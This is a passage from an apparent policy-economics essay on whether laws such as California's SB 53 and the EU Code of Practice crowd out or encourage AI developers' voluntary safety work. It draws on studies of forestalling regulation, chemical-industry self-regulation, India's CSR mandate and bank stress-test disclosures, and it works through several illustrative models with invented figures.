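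Andreoni and Payne's 75% crowding-out estimate is relevant when a government funds an evaluator or a watchdog directly. It doesn't apply to a government laboratory or to SB 53 as such, because neither gives grants to outside groups. Suppose an evaluator receives a public grant of $1 million and puts less effort into approaching foundations. At the rates in the NBER summary, it would lose $716,000 in donations and still have $425,000 more for its work. These figures are only illustrative, because a group that relies on a few large foundations raises money differently from a charity that appeals to the public. A foundation could also prevent some of the loss by approaching the evaluator itself. The evaluator might also want to keep its private donors because criticising a government agency is harder for a group that depends on the agency's money.

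Safety staff inside companies are closer to the agents in Falk and Kosfeld's experiment, but the law reaches them only through their employer, which pays any fines under SB 53. Its effect on staff therefore depends heavily on how managers apply it to daily work. If a company's lawyers turn its safety policy into a checklist and demand proof that staff have completed every item, a researcher who used to look for unexpected dangers may take this as a sign of mistrust and stop at the end of the list. The company would still comply with the law, and outsiders would find it hard to see that the researcher had stopped looking for other dangers. The day-care result gives some reason to fear that the old habits wouldn't return if Congress later overrode the state laws, although the survey respondents' habits did return.

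The law could also strengthen these employees' motivation. SB 53 holds the whole company to its published safety policy, including managers who might prefer to skip a test before a launch. This resembles the experiment in which a minimum that bound both sides did no harm. Staff who helped write the policy have also agreed to it, as Kessler and Leider's participants agreed to theirs. Whistleblower protection reduces the risk of acting on their concerns. Both effects may be small, however. Laboratory participants make a few choices for small sums, whereas safety researchers must consider their careers, their colleagues and often their shares in the company.

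Profit-seeking companies fit neither theory well. A company has no warm glow to lose and can't feel mistrusted, though its founders can. But Gneezy and Rustichini's information-based explanation could apply even to a purely selfish company. A developer that doesn't know how the state would react to careless testing may be careful for that reason alone. If it takes California's maximum fine as the worst that can happen, it may become less careful. The EU's far higher maximum would be much harder to treat as a price worth paying. Even in California, a serious failure could also bring lawsuits, drive away customers and lead legislators to pass a stricter law.

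## Voluntary safety work as a way to head off regulation

The threat of a stricter law can make companies more careful before the law exists. If legislators are considering mandatory safety tests, developers can announce their own tests in the hope that fewer people will see a need for the law. This can make the public safer, because companies would not otherwise have made the effort, but it can also leave the public worse off if it prevents a law that would have required much more.

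### What firms gain by acting first

In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (1998; journal version 2000), Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett modelled forestalling regulation as a three-stage game, using pollution as their example. First, the firms in an industry decide how much to clean up voluntarily. Consumers then see the result and decide whether to campaign for a stricter rule. Campaigning is expensive because consumers must inform themselves, organise and lobby, while the firms lobby against them. Finally, the firms compete under whatever rule the government has adopted.

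Because campaigning for a law is expensive, the public may accept less safety than the law would require. Suppose, with invented figures, that a law would add 100 units of safety, each worth 1 to the public and costing the industry 1. Campaigning for the law costs the public 40, and opposing it costs the industry 5. If firms do nothing beforehand, the public campaigns and gains 60 after campaign costs, while the industry pays 105, including the cost of its opposition.

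In the model, firms need to supply more than 60 units of voluntary safety to prevent the campaign, because voluntary work also raises the level of safety that a campaign would finally achieve and reduces what the public needs to spend on lobbying. If every 10 units of voluntary safety raise that final level by 1 and lower the campaign's cost by 1, the firms have to supply 75. A campaign would then achieve 107.5 units at a cost of 32.5, leaving the public with a net 75, the same as it already has. Both sides do better than they would in a political fight.

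The table shows how the outcome changes when campaigning becomes cheaper.

| Cost of a campaign if firms do nothing | Voluntary safety needed to prevent it | Outcome | Public's net gain | Industry's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 or more | 0 | No effort and no law | 0 | 0 |
| 40 | 75 | Firms act, no law | 75 | 75 |
| 20 | 100 | Firms act, no law | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | More than 110 | Firms do nothing, law passes | 95 | 105 |

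Firms increase their voluntary effort as the threat of a law grows, until satisfying the public would cost them more than the law itself, at which point voluntary effort collapses. In the last row, the public is slightly worse off than in the row above, even though campaigning is cheaper, because it now has to pay for a campaign that the firms' voluntary effort used to prevent. Maxwell and colleagues therefore warn governments that subsidising consumer groups can backfire.

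They prove that both sides gain from successful forestalling only if each side's lobbying has little effect on how well the other's works. They also measure the gain against the law that a campaign would have won, which is usually too weak because each consumer leaves much of the lobbying to others. A voluntary programme may therefore be better than that law and still fall well short of what would be best for society.

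The model also assumes that firms can't reverse their voluntary measures, for instance because they have built cleaner equipment into their factories. A published AI safety policy is much easier to undo. If a developer could wait until a campaign had dissolved and then weaken its policy, the public would have to organise again. The finding that consumers gain when firms forestall regulation doesn't cover this case.

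Firms can also free-ride on one another, since each would like its rivals to do the voluntary work that prevents regulation. Maxwell and colleagues find that firms can prevent a campaign for regulation in more situations if they coordinate. This supports letting competitors agree on safety practices without breaking antitrust law.

To test their theory, Maxwell and colleagues compared US states' factory releases of 17 toxic chemicals between 1987 and 1992. By their account, these chemicals were not yet subject to regulation. Total releases fell by 40%. Releases per dollar of goods were lower in states where more people belonged to the Sierra Club or the Natural Resources Defense Council, two environmental groups whose members could easily organise a campaign. Because pollution can affect membership, they used membership levels predicted from other features of each state, including education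 and voting. But states with well-educated residents may have cleaner factories for other reasons, so the result supports the theory but doesn't prove that fear of a law caused the cuts.

A disclosure law may also have helped. From 1987, the federal government required factories to report their toxic releases, and it published the first figures in 1989. The rule set no limit on pollution, but it gave campaigners free information. California's SB 53 could work similarly. Its mandatory disclosures make it cheaper to campaign for a stricter law, and the prospect of that law gives developers a reason to exceed the legal minimum. The toxic-release figures can't show how large this effect was for factories, because nobody collected comparable data before the reporting rule.

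### When the regulator waits

In this game, the public has one chance to campaign. *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2017) models an ongoing conflict between a firm, a regulator and activists who can boycott the firm. The firm may regulate itself to end a boycott or to avoid a public rule. The paper finds that the option to self-regulate saves administrative costs but also causes delay.

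A simplified example without the activists, again with invented figures, shows how the two effects are connected. Each year without safeguards costs the public 5, and a public rule costs 20 to administer. If the firm couldn't regulate itself, the regulator would impose the rule at once, because five years of harm would cost more than the rule. But if the firm might act, the regulator could save the 20 by waiting. Waiting one more year is worthwhile if the firm is more than 25% likely to act that year, because the expected saving is then greater than the 5 in harm.

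The firm has its own reason to wait. If each year of delay saves it 3, and a public rule would cost it 10 more than its own safeguards, it prefers to delay as long as the chance of a rule in the next year is below 30%. If a rule were certain, the firm would adopt safeguards first. But if the regulator were certain that the firm would do so, it would hold off, and the firm could then go back to delaying. The only stable outcome is that neither can be sure what the other will do. At the start of a year, the regulator imposes a rule with a probability of 30%. If it doesn't, the firm adopts safeguards during the year with a probability of 25%. The chance that a year passes with neither a rule nor safeguards is therefore slightly more than half.

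Egorov and Harstad find that when no regulator is active, private pressure and self-regulation benefit activists and hurt firms, because a boycott can win safeguards that nobody else would have required. An active regulator reverses this result, because self-regulation then takes the place of a public rule. In a 2013 version of the paper, they add that when a regulator is active, activists boycott to make public regulation more likely. By this reasoning, a group that campaigns for AI safety should be more pleased with a company's pledge in a country where no law is likely than in one where legislators are already drafting a bill.

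### How voters and officials respond

Voluntary safety work can head off regulation only if it satisfies the people who would otherwise demand a law. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) tested this in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, using experiments with voters, environmental activists and government officials. They asked people whether they supported strict rules, such as a ban on plastic packaging for food and drink, then described a voluntary programme and asked again.

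The programmes differed in how much they required and how many companies took part. In the packaging example, companies promised containers with either 30% or 70% recycled content, and either half or all of the industry joined. Modest programmes reduced support for strict rules in all three groups. In a 2017 draft, Malhotra and colleagues reported that this effect appeared only when nearly all companies had joined. The published version makes the more cautious claim that the effect was strongest when all companies had joined.

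Malhotra (2019), in a summary for Stanford's business school, gave results from simulations of who would win the political contest:

| Voluntary programme | Share of cases in which supporters of strict rules prevail |
|---|---|
| None | 68% |
| All companies, weak promise | 16% |
| All companies, strong promise | 4% |

A strong promise from only part of the industry made little difference. An industry could therefore gain most of the political benefit by getting every company to promise very little. However, these figures come from survey answers, not legislative votes. Asking the same people twice may also have encouraged them to change their answers, since only the programme had changed between the questions.

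*Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* (Dana and Nadler, 2019) found in two studies that when companies announced practices such as sustainable forestry and cage-free eggs, this could instead increase public support for laws requiring them, though the effect depended on people's political views. An announcement may draw attention to a problem, and it also suggests that companies can afford the solution.

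The results are compatible if support depends on how far a law goes beyond what companies already do. A ban on plastic packaging is much stricter than a promise to use recycled plastic, whereas Dana and Nadler asked about laws that copied corporate practice. Voluntary AI safety work might likewise weaken support for licensing or mandatory audits and strengthen support for a law that makes developers publish safety policies. California's governor vetoed SB 1047 and signed the milder SB 53, which seems to fit this pattern, but the legislature passed both bills, so the outcomes are weak evidence of public demand.

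A company may even want its voluntary work to become law. Dana and Nadler cite a theory that some firms adopt costly measures to trigger a rule that raises their rivals' costs. A developer that already pays for extensive testing would lose little from a law requiring it, while a competitor that had skipped the tests would have to start paying for them.

### Responsible Care and the lack of sanctions

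The best-studied programme of this kind is Responsible Care, which the chemical industry created after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Members of the US industry's trade association promised to follow shared codes on pollution and safety. In its early years, the programme had no independent checks and no explicit penalties for members that broke the codes.

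*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared the toxic releases of members of the chemical industry's voluntary programme with those of other chemical companies, allowing for the size and type of their factories. Companies that polluted more than others in their sector were more likely to join. After the programme began, members reduced their pollution more slowly than non-members. Some companies seem to have used membership to improve their reputation without doing the work it called for. Maxwell and colleagues report that Union Carbide used the programme as a reason to refuse stricter environmental practices.

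Comparing members with non-members can mislead, because companies chose whether to join. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to correct for this and still found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted air pollution by about 16%. But their companion study, *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents*, found that the programme reduced accidents by roughly two thirds.

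Companies' own interests could explain the difference. An explosion destroys the company's plant and kills its workers, so even a selfish company benefits from shared advice on preventing one. Routine pollution mainly harms the neighbours. If AI developers behave the same way, voluntary programmes will do more to prevent failures that hurt the developer, such as the theft of its models, than to prevent harm to outsiders. Promises to protect outsiders would then most need independent checks and penalties.

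### The White House and Seoul commitments

In July 2023, seven AI companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. A year later, nine more had joined. The companies promised to test their models with outside experts, share information about risks, and report publicly on what their models could and couldn't do. They also promised to protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who steals the weights can run the model.

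*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) graded all 16 companies on the eight commitments, using a detailed scoring scheme and public evidence of compliance. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, but the average was only a little over half. For model weight security, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

A company that scored zero may still have protected its weights and kept quiet about how, so as not to help thieves. Protecting the weights is also in the developer's own interest, so disclosure may be a poorer guide to conduct for this commitment than for any other. The low score does show that outsiders couldn't tell whether most companies had kept their word. The grades can't show whether the commitments changed anything, because Wang and colleagues did not measure what the companies would have done without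 them.

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 were more specific. Sixteen companies signed at first, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety policy by the next international summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The policy had to define thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable. Each company also promised not to develop or release a model if it couldn't keep the risks below those thresholds.

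Wildeford's newsletter essay *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, written during the Paris summit, lists new policies from Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and the Emirati company G42, along with updates from others. METR counted 12 companies that had published such policies by late 2025, so at least eight of the 20 signatories had missed the deadline by many months. The Midas Project's low grades suggest that publishing a policy was easier than doing the rest of what the companies had promised.

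In Malhotra's terms, the White House commitments were a broad programme with fairly weak promises. Nearly every leading American developer had joined, but none had to prove compliance. If the pattern seen with plastic packaging also holds for AI, such a programme should be good at reducing demand for a law, whether or not it makes the models safer.

### Delay or a first draft

Some evidence suggests that the commitments delayed regulation. The companies said in 2023 that they intended to keep their promises until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force, and Congress has still not passed such a law. In August 2025, OpenAI asked California's governor to treat developers as complying with the state's requirements if they had signed the EU's Code of Practice or made a testing agreement with CAISI, which would have let a voluntary agreement replace state law. SB 53 contains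 no such general exemption.

But the lack of a federal law may have had nothing to do with the commitments. *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon, 2000) argues that governments may use voluntary agreements as a weak substitute when political opposition makes a stronger policy impossible. In 2023, the White House could get promises from companies much faster than it could get a law from a divided Congress, and the voluntary pact it signed with six companies in September 2026 may have a similar explanation. If a law had no chance of passing, the commitments can't have delayed it. The 2023 promises also didn't satisfy the White House. Three months after obtaining them, President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety test results to the government.

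President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. Within weeks, several companies that had made the Seoul commitments published their first safety policies. If fear of federal regulation had been their main motive, they should have lost interest in the commitments after the revocation. That fear can't have been their only reason, and they may have been responding to the summit deadline, the EU or California legislators.

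There is more direct evidence that voluntary work supplied the text of later laws. California's legislature cited industry practice in SB 53 and required safety policies to cover risk thresholds and the security of unreleased model weights, both of which appeared in the earlier commitments. Wildeford writes that safety rules usually develop this way, with individual companies trying a practice, an industry adopting it, and legislators making it compulsory if too few companies follow it. Airlines, for example, developed standards through their own associations before the US government turned them into regulations.

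A widely adopted promise can acquire legal force even without a new law. Wildeford points out that courts often judge negligence by what similar companies do. A developer that skips a test its competitors all perform may therefore find it harder to defend itself if its model causes harm. This gives companies a reason to keep their promises, but also to promise less.

Voluntary commitments could provide the text for a law but also delay its passage. Aviation standards developed over decades, and Wildeford doubts that AI leaves enough time for a similar process. Legislators who wait to see which practices work may write a better law, but a severe accident could happen before they pass it.

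Lawmakers also copied the commitments selectively. SB 53 requires developers to publish their thresholds and follow their own policies, but it doesn't require them to stop developing a model whose risks they can't control. The promise to stop was the most demanding one made in Seoul, and it remained voluntary. Companies could therefore withdraw it more easily than they could escape a legal requirement, as Anthropic showed in February 2026 when it weakened its own pledge to pause.

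## What firms in other industries did when voluntary practice became law

A new legal minimum divides an industry into leaders, which already do more than it requires, and laggards, which do less. Laggards have to improve or break the law. Leaders can carry on as before, cut back or do even more, and theory alone can't settle which they will choose. In studies of other industries, leaders cut back under an Indian law on corporate giving, but banks and other companies disclosed more than they legally had to.

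### India's 2% rule

In 2013, India became the first country to tell companies how much of their profit to spend on social responsibility. The rule covers companies with a net profit above 50 million rupees (about $770,000 at the time), or with high sales or net worth. They should spend at least 2% of their average profit over the previous three years on causes such as education, health or the environment. If they spend less, they must explain why. A company without an acceptable explanation faces a fine of about $150 for the first day and $15 for each day after.

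Dharmapala and Khanna (2016), in *The Impact of Mandated Corporate Social Responsibility*, compared companies' social responsibility spending in the year before the rule took effect with their spending in the first year under it. The stock market regulator had already told India's 100 largest companies to disclose this spending, and they found complete figures for 55 of them.

| Spending in the year to March 2014 | Companies | Average share of profit, 2014 | Average share of profit, 2015 | Total, 2014 (billion rupees) | Total, 2015 (billion rupees) |
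|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2% of profit | 45 | 0.8% | 1.5% | 14.1 | 22.6 |
| 2% of profit or more | 10 | 2.7% | 2.2% | 16.4 | 13.0 |

The ten leaders supplied more than half of the money before the law and cut their spending by about a fifth after it. The laggards' increase more than offset this cut, so total spending rose by 16%.

Ten companies is a very small sample, and the law applied to all 55, so there were no exempt large companies to compare them with. The leaders might have had an unusually generous year in 2014 and then returned to normal. Dharmapala and Khanna tested this explanation. The typical company spent about 1% of its profit in 2014, so if companies were returning to normal, those spending between 1% and 2% should have cut back. Instead, they raised their spending by 0.4 percentage points on average. Many companies also ended up at almost exactly 2% in 2015, some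 from above and others from below. Changes in profits explain only a small part of the leaders' fall.

Some of the fall may still reflect a change in what companies counted. Under the new rules, spending that benefits employees or takes place outside India doesn't qualify. A company that included such spending in its 2014 figure and left it out in 2015 would appear to have cut back even if it hadn't.

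Dharmapala and Khanna's model predicted that leaders would not respond, because the rule left their costs and benefits unchanged. They suggest several reasons why leaders responded anyway. Spending 4% may have shown customers that a company was unusually responsible when many of its rivals spent nothing. Once those rivals had to spend 2%, the company might have needed to spend 8% to stand out as clearly, and may have decided that it wasn't worth it. Managers may also have taken the legal 2% as the normal amount to give, or lost some of their own motivation to give.

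*Does a Government Mandate Crowd Out Voluntary Corporate Social Responsibility?* (Rajgopal and Tantri, 2023) offers some support for the reputation explanation. It found that companies that had given voluntarily before the law spent less on social responsibility afterwards and more on advertising, as if to regain the attention their giving used to attract. Columbia Business School reports that an earlier version of the study found a 67% fall in giving. The school also quotes an executive who said that giving had once built the company's reputation but was now only a matter of legal compliance.

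The two studies don't fully agree. Rajgopal and Tantri's voluntary givers include companies that gave less than 2%, but such companies increased their spending in Dharmapala and Khanna's sample. Differences between the samples may explain this, since the 55 companies were among the largest and most closely watched in India. If small voluntary givers did cut back, they can't have been treating 2% as a target, because that would have meant spending more. Lost motivation or reputation would be a better explanation.

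The law did affect companies that had given nothing. In a wider sample of nearly 4,000 companies, Dharmapala and Khanna found that it made covered companies about 33 percentage points more likely to report any spending. But they counted companies that had disclosed nothing as having spent nothing, so some of this increase may be old spending that companies reported for the first time.

*India and Its Corporate Social Responsibility Mandate*, a 2019 book chapter, is more favourable, claiming that more and more companies were spending above the 2% minimum. That could be true even if the original leaders had cut back, because former laggards may have passed the minimum. Spending also doesn't measure how much good companies do. *Beyond disclosure*, a paper on the Indian law, describes the concern that companies with no wish to help will choose projects that please politicians or benefit their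 own managers.

### What banks disclosed after the stress tests

A stress test estimates whether a bank would still have enough capital after a severe economic shock. In 2010 and again in 2011, during the eurozone debt crisis, European supervisors tested about 90 banks and published each bank's results. In 2010 they also asked banks to publish their holdings of government debt by country, and in July 2011 the supervisors themselves released more detailed figures for each bank. They did not commit to doing so regularly, and accounting rules gave banks a lot of freedom over what to include in their own reports. A bank could therefore have stopped disclosing the figures after the test.

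Many banks instead began to include them. *Mandatory supervisory disclosure, voluntary disclosure, and risk-taking of financial institutions* (Bischof and Daske, 2012) examined 2,012 reports from 82 tested banks, 104 untested banks and 87 insurance companies. The table shows how the share of institutions disclosing each detail changed in the first report after the test.

| Detail | Test that made it public | Tested banks | Untested institutions |
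|---|---|---|---|
| Government debt held, by country | 2010 | +16 points | +2 points |
| How the bank accounted for that debt | July 2011 | +49 points | +12 points |
| When the debt fell due | July 2011 | +34 points | +11 points |
| Other lending, by country | July 2011 | +14 points | No real change |

The timing suggests that the tests contributed to this increase. Banks started to report each new detail just after the supervisors had released it. Investors were demanding more information from every bank during the crisis, but they are unlikely to have suddenly wanted to know about accounting methods in July 2011 and about credit derivatives that December.

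The evidence for 2010 is weaker. The share of tested banks disclosing their government debt by country rose almost as much in the second set of reports after the test as in the first, so the first rise may have been part of a longer trend. Once Bischof and Daske allowed for differences such as size, tested banks were no longer significantly quicker to start disclosing. Supervisors didn't choose the tested banks at random, and national regulators may have privately pressed some of them to disclose. Italy's market regulator issued a statement on the subject shortly before ten companies made their first disclosures, though the results hold without those companies.

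Banks were also selective about what they volunteered. Those with smaller or shrinking holdings of risky government debt disclosed them sooner, so investors could draw conclusions from a bank's silence. In the published version of their research, *Mandatory Disclosure, Voluntary Disclosure, and Stock Market Liquidity*, Bischof and Daske (2013) examined the gap between the prices at which traders buy and sell a bank's shares, which widens when traders fear that others know more than they do. The gap generally widened for tested banks after the 2011 test, but all of the increase came from banks that did not keep up their disclosures. Silence may not have caused the whole difference between these banks and the others, because weak banks may have had other reasons to stay silent and other problems that worried traders.

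### Information security after Sarbanes-Oxley

The US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after a series of accounting scandals. It makes the chief executive and finance chief of every listed company certify that the company has adequate internal controls, the procedures that keep its financial reports accurate. It doesn't specifically require companies to report how they protect their computer systems. Yet Lawrence Gordon, Martin Loeb and two colleagues found that such reporting more than doubled after the act, according to Smith School's *Information security disclosures after Sarbanes-Oxely* (2007). They examined over 27,000 annual filings from 2000 to 2004 and used year-to-year changes to remove the existing trend.

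*To Tell or Not to Tell* (Sohail, 2006) links the act to information security because a company can hardly vouch for financial records stored on computers if outsiders could alter them. Many companies may therefore have thought that the law expected them to mention security. If so, some of the apparently voluntary disclosure came from caution about an unclear duty.

Sarbanes-Oxley covered all listed companies at once, so the study has no comparison group like the untested banks. Some of the increase would probably have happened without the act, because computer crime was also becoming more common and California passed a law in 2002 on reporting security breaches.

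It is also unclear whether companies became more secure. Gordon warned that they were not increasing their security budgets in line with the problem's growing importance. Loeb suggested that some companies disclosed breaches because the news would come out anyway. Still, Sohail found in a sample of 1,637 companies that investors valued voluntary security disclosures, which gave companies a financial reason to make them.

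### Factory codes and national labour law

Many multinational companies make their suppliers follow a private code on working conditions. *Codes in context* (Toffel, Short and Ouellet, 2015) was one of the first large comparisons of the conditions under which factories follow these codes. According to a summary by Toffel (2014), factories were more likely to comply in countries with strict labour law and active participation in the treaties of the International Labour Organization, the UN agency for workers' rights. If public law crowded out private codes, compliance might instead be lower where labour law is strict. An earlier version of the paper, *Reinforcing Regulatory Regimes*, also found better compliance in countries with a free press and many active campaign groups. Distelhorst (2018) likewise argues that local institutions remain the best predictor of whether suppliers comply with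 private codes.

These results count against the idea that strong law makes private rules redundant, but they don't show that the law caused factories to do more voluntarily. Countries with strict labour law may also be richer or have different kinds of factories. The codes also overlap with the law, so a factory that pays the legal minimum wage because it fears the state will satisfy a code that requires the same wage without doing anything extra. The multinational's code then adds only what goes beyond national law, and a general measure of compliance doesn't separate that from what the law already requires.

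### Why the responses differed

India's law gave companies a number that they could meet exactly. A company spending 3% of its profit could see that the law didn't require a third of that. Sarbanes-Oxley has no such number for information security. A company can't know exactly how much disclosure would satisfy the law, so a cautious one may disclose more. A vague duty can therefore prompt effort that a precise one would not, although it can also lead companies to spend money on paperwork that protects them in court without protecting anyone else.

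It also matters whether outsiders can see when a company does more than the minimum, but visibility alone didn't keep India's leading companies from cutting back. The largest companies published their spending both before and after the law, though they seem to have received less credit for it afterward. Investors had never expected much commercial benefit from the spending. When news of the planned rule broke in 2010, the share prices of companies just above the profit threshold fell by about 3% compared with those just below it, which suggests that investors saw the required spending mostly as a cost. Bank investors, by contrast, had a strong reason to reward openness because they could lose money if a bank was hiding risky debt. The stress tests also gave them figures they could use to check and compare what banks said.

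Enforcement mainly affects the laggards. Only about a third of the large Indian companies for which Dharmapala and Khanna had usable data reached 2% in the first year. Nearly all the others gave an explanation, such as not having found enough worthy causes in time. After two years, according to Columbia Business School, 37 of the 100 largest companies were still below 2%. More active inspectors might have closed that gap, but they would have had no reason to object when a leading company cut its spending from 3% to 2%.

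The factory studies suggest that journalists and campaign groups can also put pressure on leaders. A newspaper can criticise a company for abandoning its own higher standard, even though a labour inspector can only enforce what the law requires. The early years of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme suggest that promises may mean little without such attention or some other check.

### Four developers and one legal minimum

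An invented example shows how the responses of leaders and laggards combine. Four AI developers commission different amounts of outside testing for each new model, and a law then requires at least 20 days of it.

| Developer | Days before the law | Days after, if all comply | Days after, if enforcement is weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 25 | 25 |
| B | 30 | 20 | 20 |
| C | 5 | 20 | 15 |
| D | 0 | 20 | 10 |
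| Total | 75 | 85 | 70 |

If everyone complies, the total rises by 10 days, even though A and B together cut 25 days. If enforcement is weak, A and B cut just as much, but C and D don't add enough to make up for it, and the total falls. India's enforcement was weak, but its total spending didn't fall, because laggards far outnumbered leaders and raised their spending enough to offset the leaders' cuts.

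The total also gives every day of testing equal weight. The first days probably reveal the most obvious dangers, so D's first 20 days may prevent more harm than A's last 15 did. If so, the law has improved public safety more than the total suggests. But if A and B train the most capable models, the most important dangers may appear only in long tests, and the 35 extra days at C and D would be a poor substitute for the 25 that A and B dropped. The industry total is the same in both cases, so a regulator would need figures for each developer and each model to tell which had happened.

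### Applying these results to AI developers

The Indian evidence for crowding out among leaders comes from ten companies, not many more than the number of leading AI developers. They were enough to show a pattern because they all reported their spending in rupees, under a rule with a fixed percentage. AI safety work has no common unit. If a developer ran as many tests as before but gave testers less time or a weaker version of the model, a count of tests would not show the change.

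Safety testing also differs from charitable spending in ways that make leaders less likely to cut back. A company that pays for a village school gains little beyond a better reputation. A developer that finds a dangerous flaw before release may avoid a lawsuit or losing important customers, so it has reasons to keep testing beyond the legal minimum even if it no longer gets public credit. These reasons are weaker for harms that nobody could trace to the developer, or that would be too large for it to pay for.

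The disclosure studies are closer to the AI laws, most of which require developers to publish documents, not to spend a set amount. But the banks disclosed figures in a format that supervisors had standardised, so investors could use them immediately. A developer's description of its safety tests is much harder to compare with a rival's. Unless customers, investors or journalists can tell a thorough test from a superficial one, they can't reward the developer that does more. The banks' greater openness is also only indirect evidence about safety. The banks with the worst test results reduced their holdings of risky government debt by more than others, but Bischof and Daske could not separate the effect of publication from the effects of regulators' other actions during the crisis.

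The comparison between countries is the hardest to apply to AI, because factories in different countries can follow the same private code under different laws, whereas a few AI developers release the same models almost everywhere.

Most of these studies also cover only the first few years of a new rule, and the Indian comparison of leaders and laggards covers only one year. Spending 2% of profit meant the same thing throughout that time, but 20 days of testing might be generous for one AI model and inadequate for its successor a year later. The data would show no change at a developer that kept to 20 days, even if its testing was no longer adequate for the risks.

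## Laws that bind AI developers to their own safety policies

California's SB 53 makes each large AI developer write its own safety policy and lets the state fine it for breaking that policy. The minimum standard therefore differs between companies, whereas a law that required, for example, 20 days of testing would set one minimum for every developer. A company can also lower its own minimum by rewriting its policy.

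### The wording in California and the EU

SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety policy. According to AGORA's copy of the act, the policy must describe how the company approaches ten topics, including safeguards and outside testing. The act doesn't set how strict the policy must be on any of them. A company could probably cover outside testing by promising to use outside testers whenever it finds them useful.

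The policy has to cover only catastrophic risk. The act defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

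Developers must review their policies at least once a year and may change them at any time. After a "material modification", a developer has 30 days to publish the new text and a justification. The act doesn't define a material modification or set a standard for an adequate justification. It also doesn't forbid changes that weaken the policy, so a developer that expects to break a commitment can remove it first.

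The act also bans any "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk or how a developer manages it, and large developers may not mislead the public about whether they follow their policies. Statements made in good faith are exempt if they were reasonable in the circumstances. The exemption covers only statements, so a developer that breaks its policy by honest mistake still breaks the law, although the penalty depends on the violation's severity. Only the state's Attorney General can sue. Amendments to the bill added the good-faith exemption and reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

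Singer, Ziosi and colleagues call this approach "trust but verify". Companies have most of the technical expertise, so the state trusts them to choose their own safety practices and then checks what they say about those practices. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* argues that the act secures only a "disclosure of intentions" because it doesn't require independent checks on whether companies carry them out.

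The EU's Code of Practice gives developers less freedom. Companies that sign it must write a policy that meets specified criteria for risk management (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). They must also reassess the policy at least every 12 months and send each update to the EU's AI Office within five business days, with a changelog explaining how and why the policy changed (Zhu, 2026, *Silent Revision*). Following the code is one way to show compliance with the AI Act.

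### Why a binding promise may be stronger but rarer

Suppose a developer promises not to release a model before finishing a certain safety test. In this invented example, the test has a 10% chance each year of running late. Waiting for a late test would cost the company $20 million, while breaking the promise would cost it $5 million in lost trust. Without a law requiring it to keep the promise, the company would release the model without waiting, so customers who understand this have little reason to value the promise.

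A law adds a possible fine. The company now keeps its promise if

R + p·F > C

where R is the loss of trust, F is the fine, p is the chance of having to pay it, and C is the cost of keeping the promise. But the company can also remove the promise from its policy. It has reason to leave it in only if

B > q × (the smaller of C and R + p·F)

where B is the yearly benefit of having made the promise, such as more business from cautious customers, and q is the chance that the test runs late. The right-hand side is the promise's expected cost. When the test is late, the company either waits or breaks its promise, whichever is cheaper.

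| Fine for a breach | Chance of paying it | What the company does if the test is late | Yearly benefit needed to keep the promise in the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | Releases the model | $0.5 million |
| $1 million | 50% | Releases the model | $0.55 million |
| $300 million | 10% | Waits for the test | $2 million |

A $300 million fine, the EU maximum for a company with $10 billion in revenue, makes the promise believable. Customers should then value the promise more, but it also costs the company four times as much as before. The law will have produced a stronger promise if the benefit to the company rises above $2 million; otherwise, the company will delete the promise.

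SB 53's $1 million maximum penalty has very little effect in either direction. Even if the company were certain to pay, breaking the promise would be cheaper than keeping it unless the state proved more than 15 violations. The old $10 million maximum wouldn't have been enough for a single violation either. SB 53 may have more effect through publicity. If a court found that a company had broken its own safety policy, the loss of trust could cost the company much more than $5 million, and the act's whistleblower protections make a breach more likely to come to light.

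A company can also make a promise harder to break by making it vague. If a policy contains 100 precise promises and the company has a 1% chance of accidentally breaking each one in a given year, it should expect about one breach a year. If it instead promises to run its tests "where appropriate", almost nothing it does will be a provable breach. SB 53 penalises companies for breaking promises but not for making vague ones.

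The ban on misleading statements may have a similar effect. A commenter on the LessWrong post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* argues that the ban gives companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all. Large developers can't avoid the subject completely, because they must publish summaries of their risk assessments with each new model. But their executives could say less in interviews, where they have sometimes been franker than in official documents.

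### Vague policies before the law

Many policies were already vague before SB 53 took effect. In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues at the research group SaferAI graded the policies of 12 developers on 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A policy that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most developers could have improved a great deal by adopting one another's practices.

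All 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Many used phrases such as "may consider" for important decisions, including whether to pause development, and it was often unclear who would decide. Such wording makes it hard to tell what would count as a breach.

Like the watchdogs' grades, these grades measure what companies wrote rather than what they did, and they depend on the graders' judgement. But the study gives a baseline from just before SB 53 took effect, so the law did not necessarily cause any vagueness found in policies in 2026.

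### What changed when developers revised their policies

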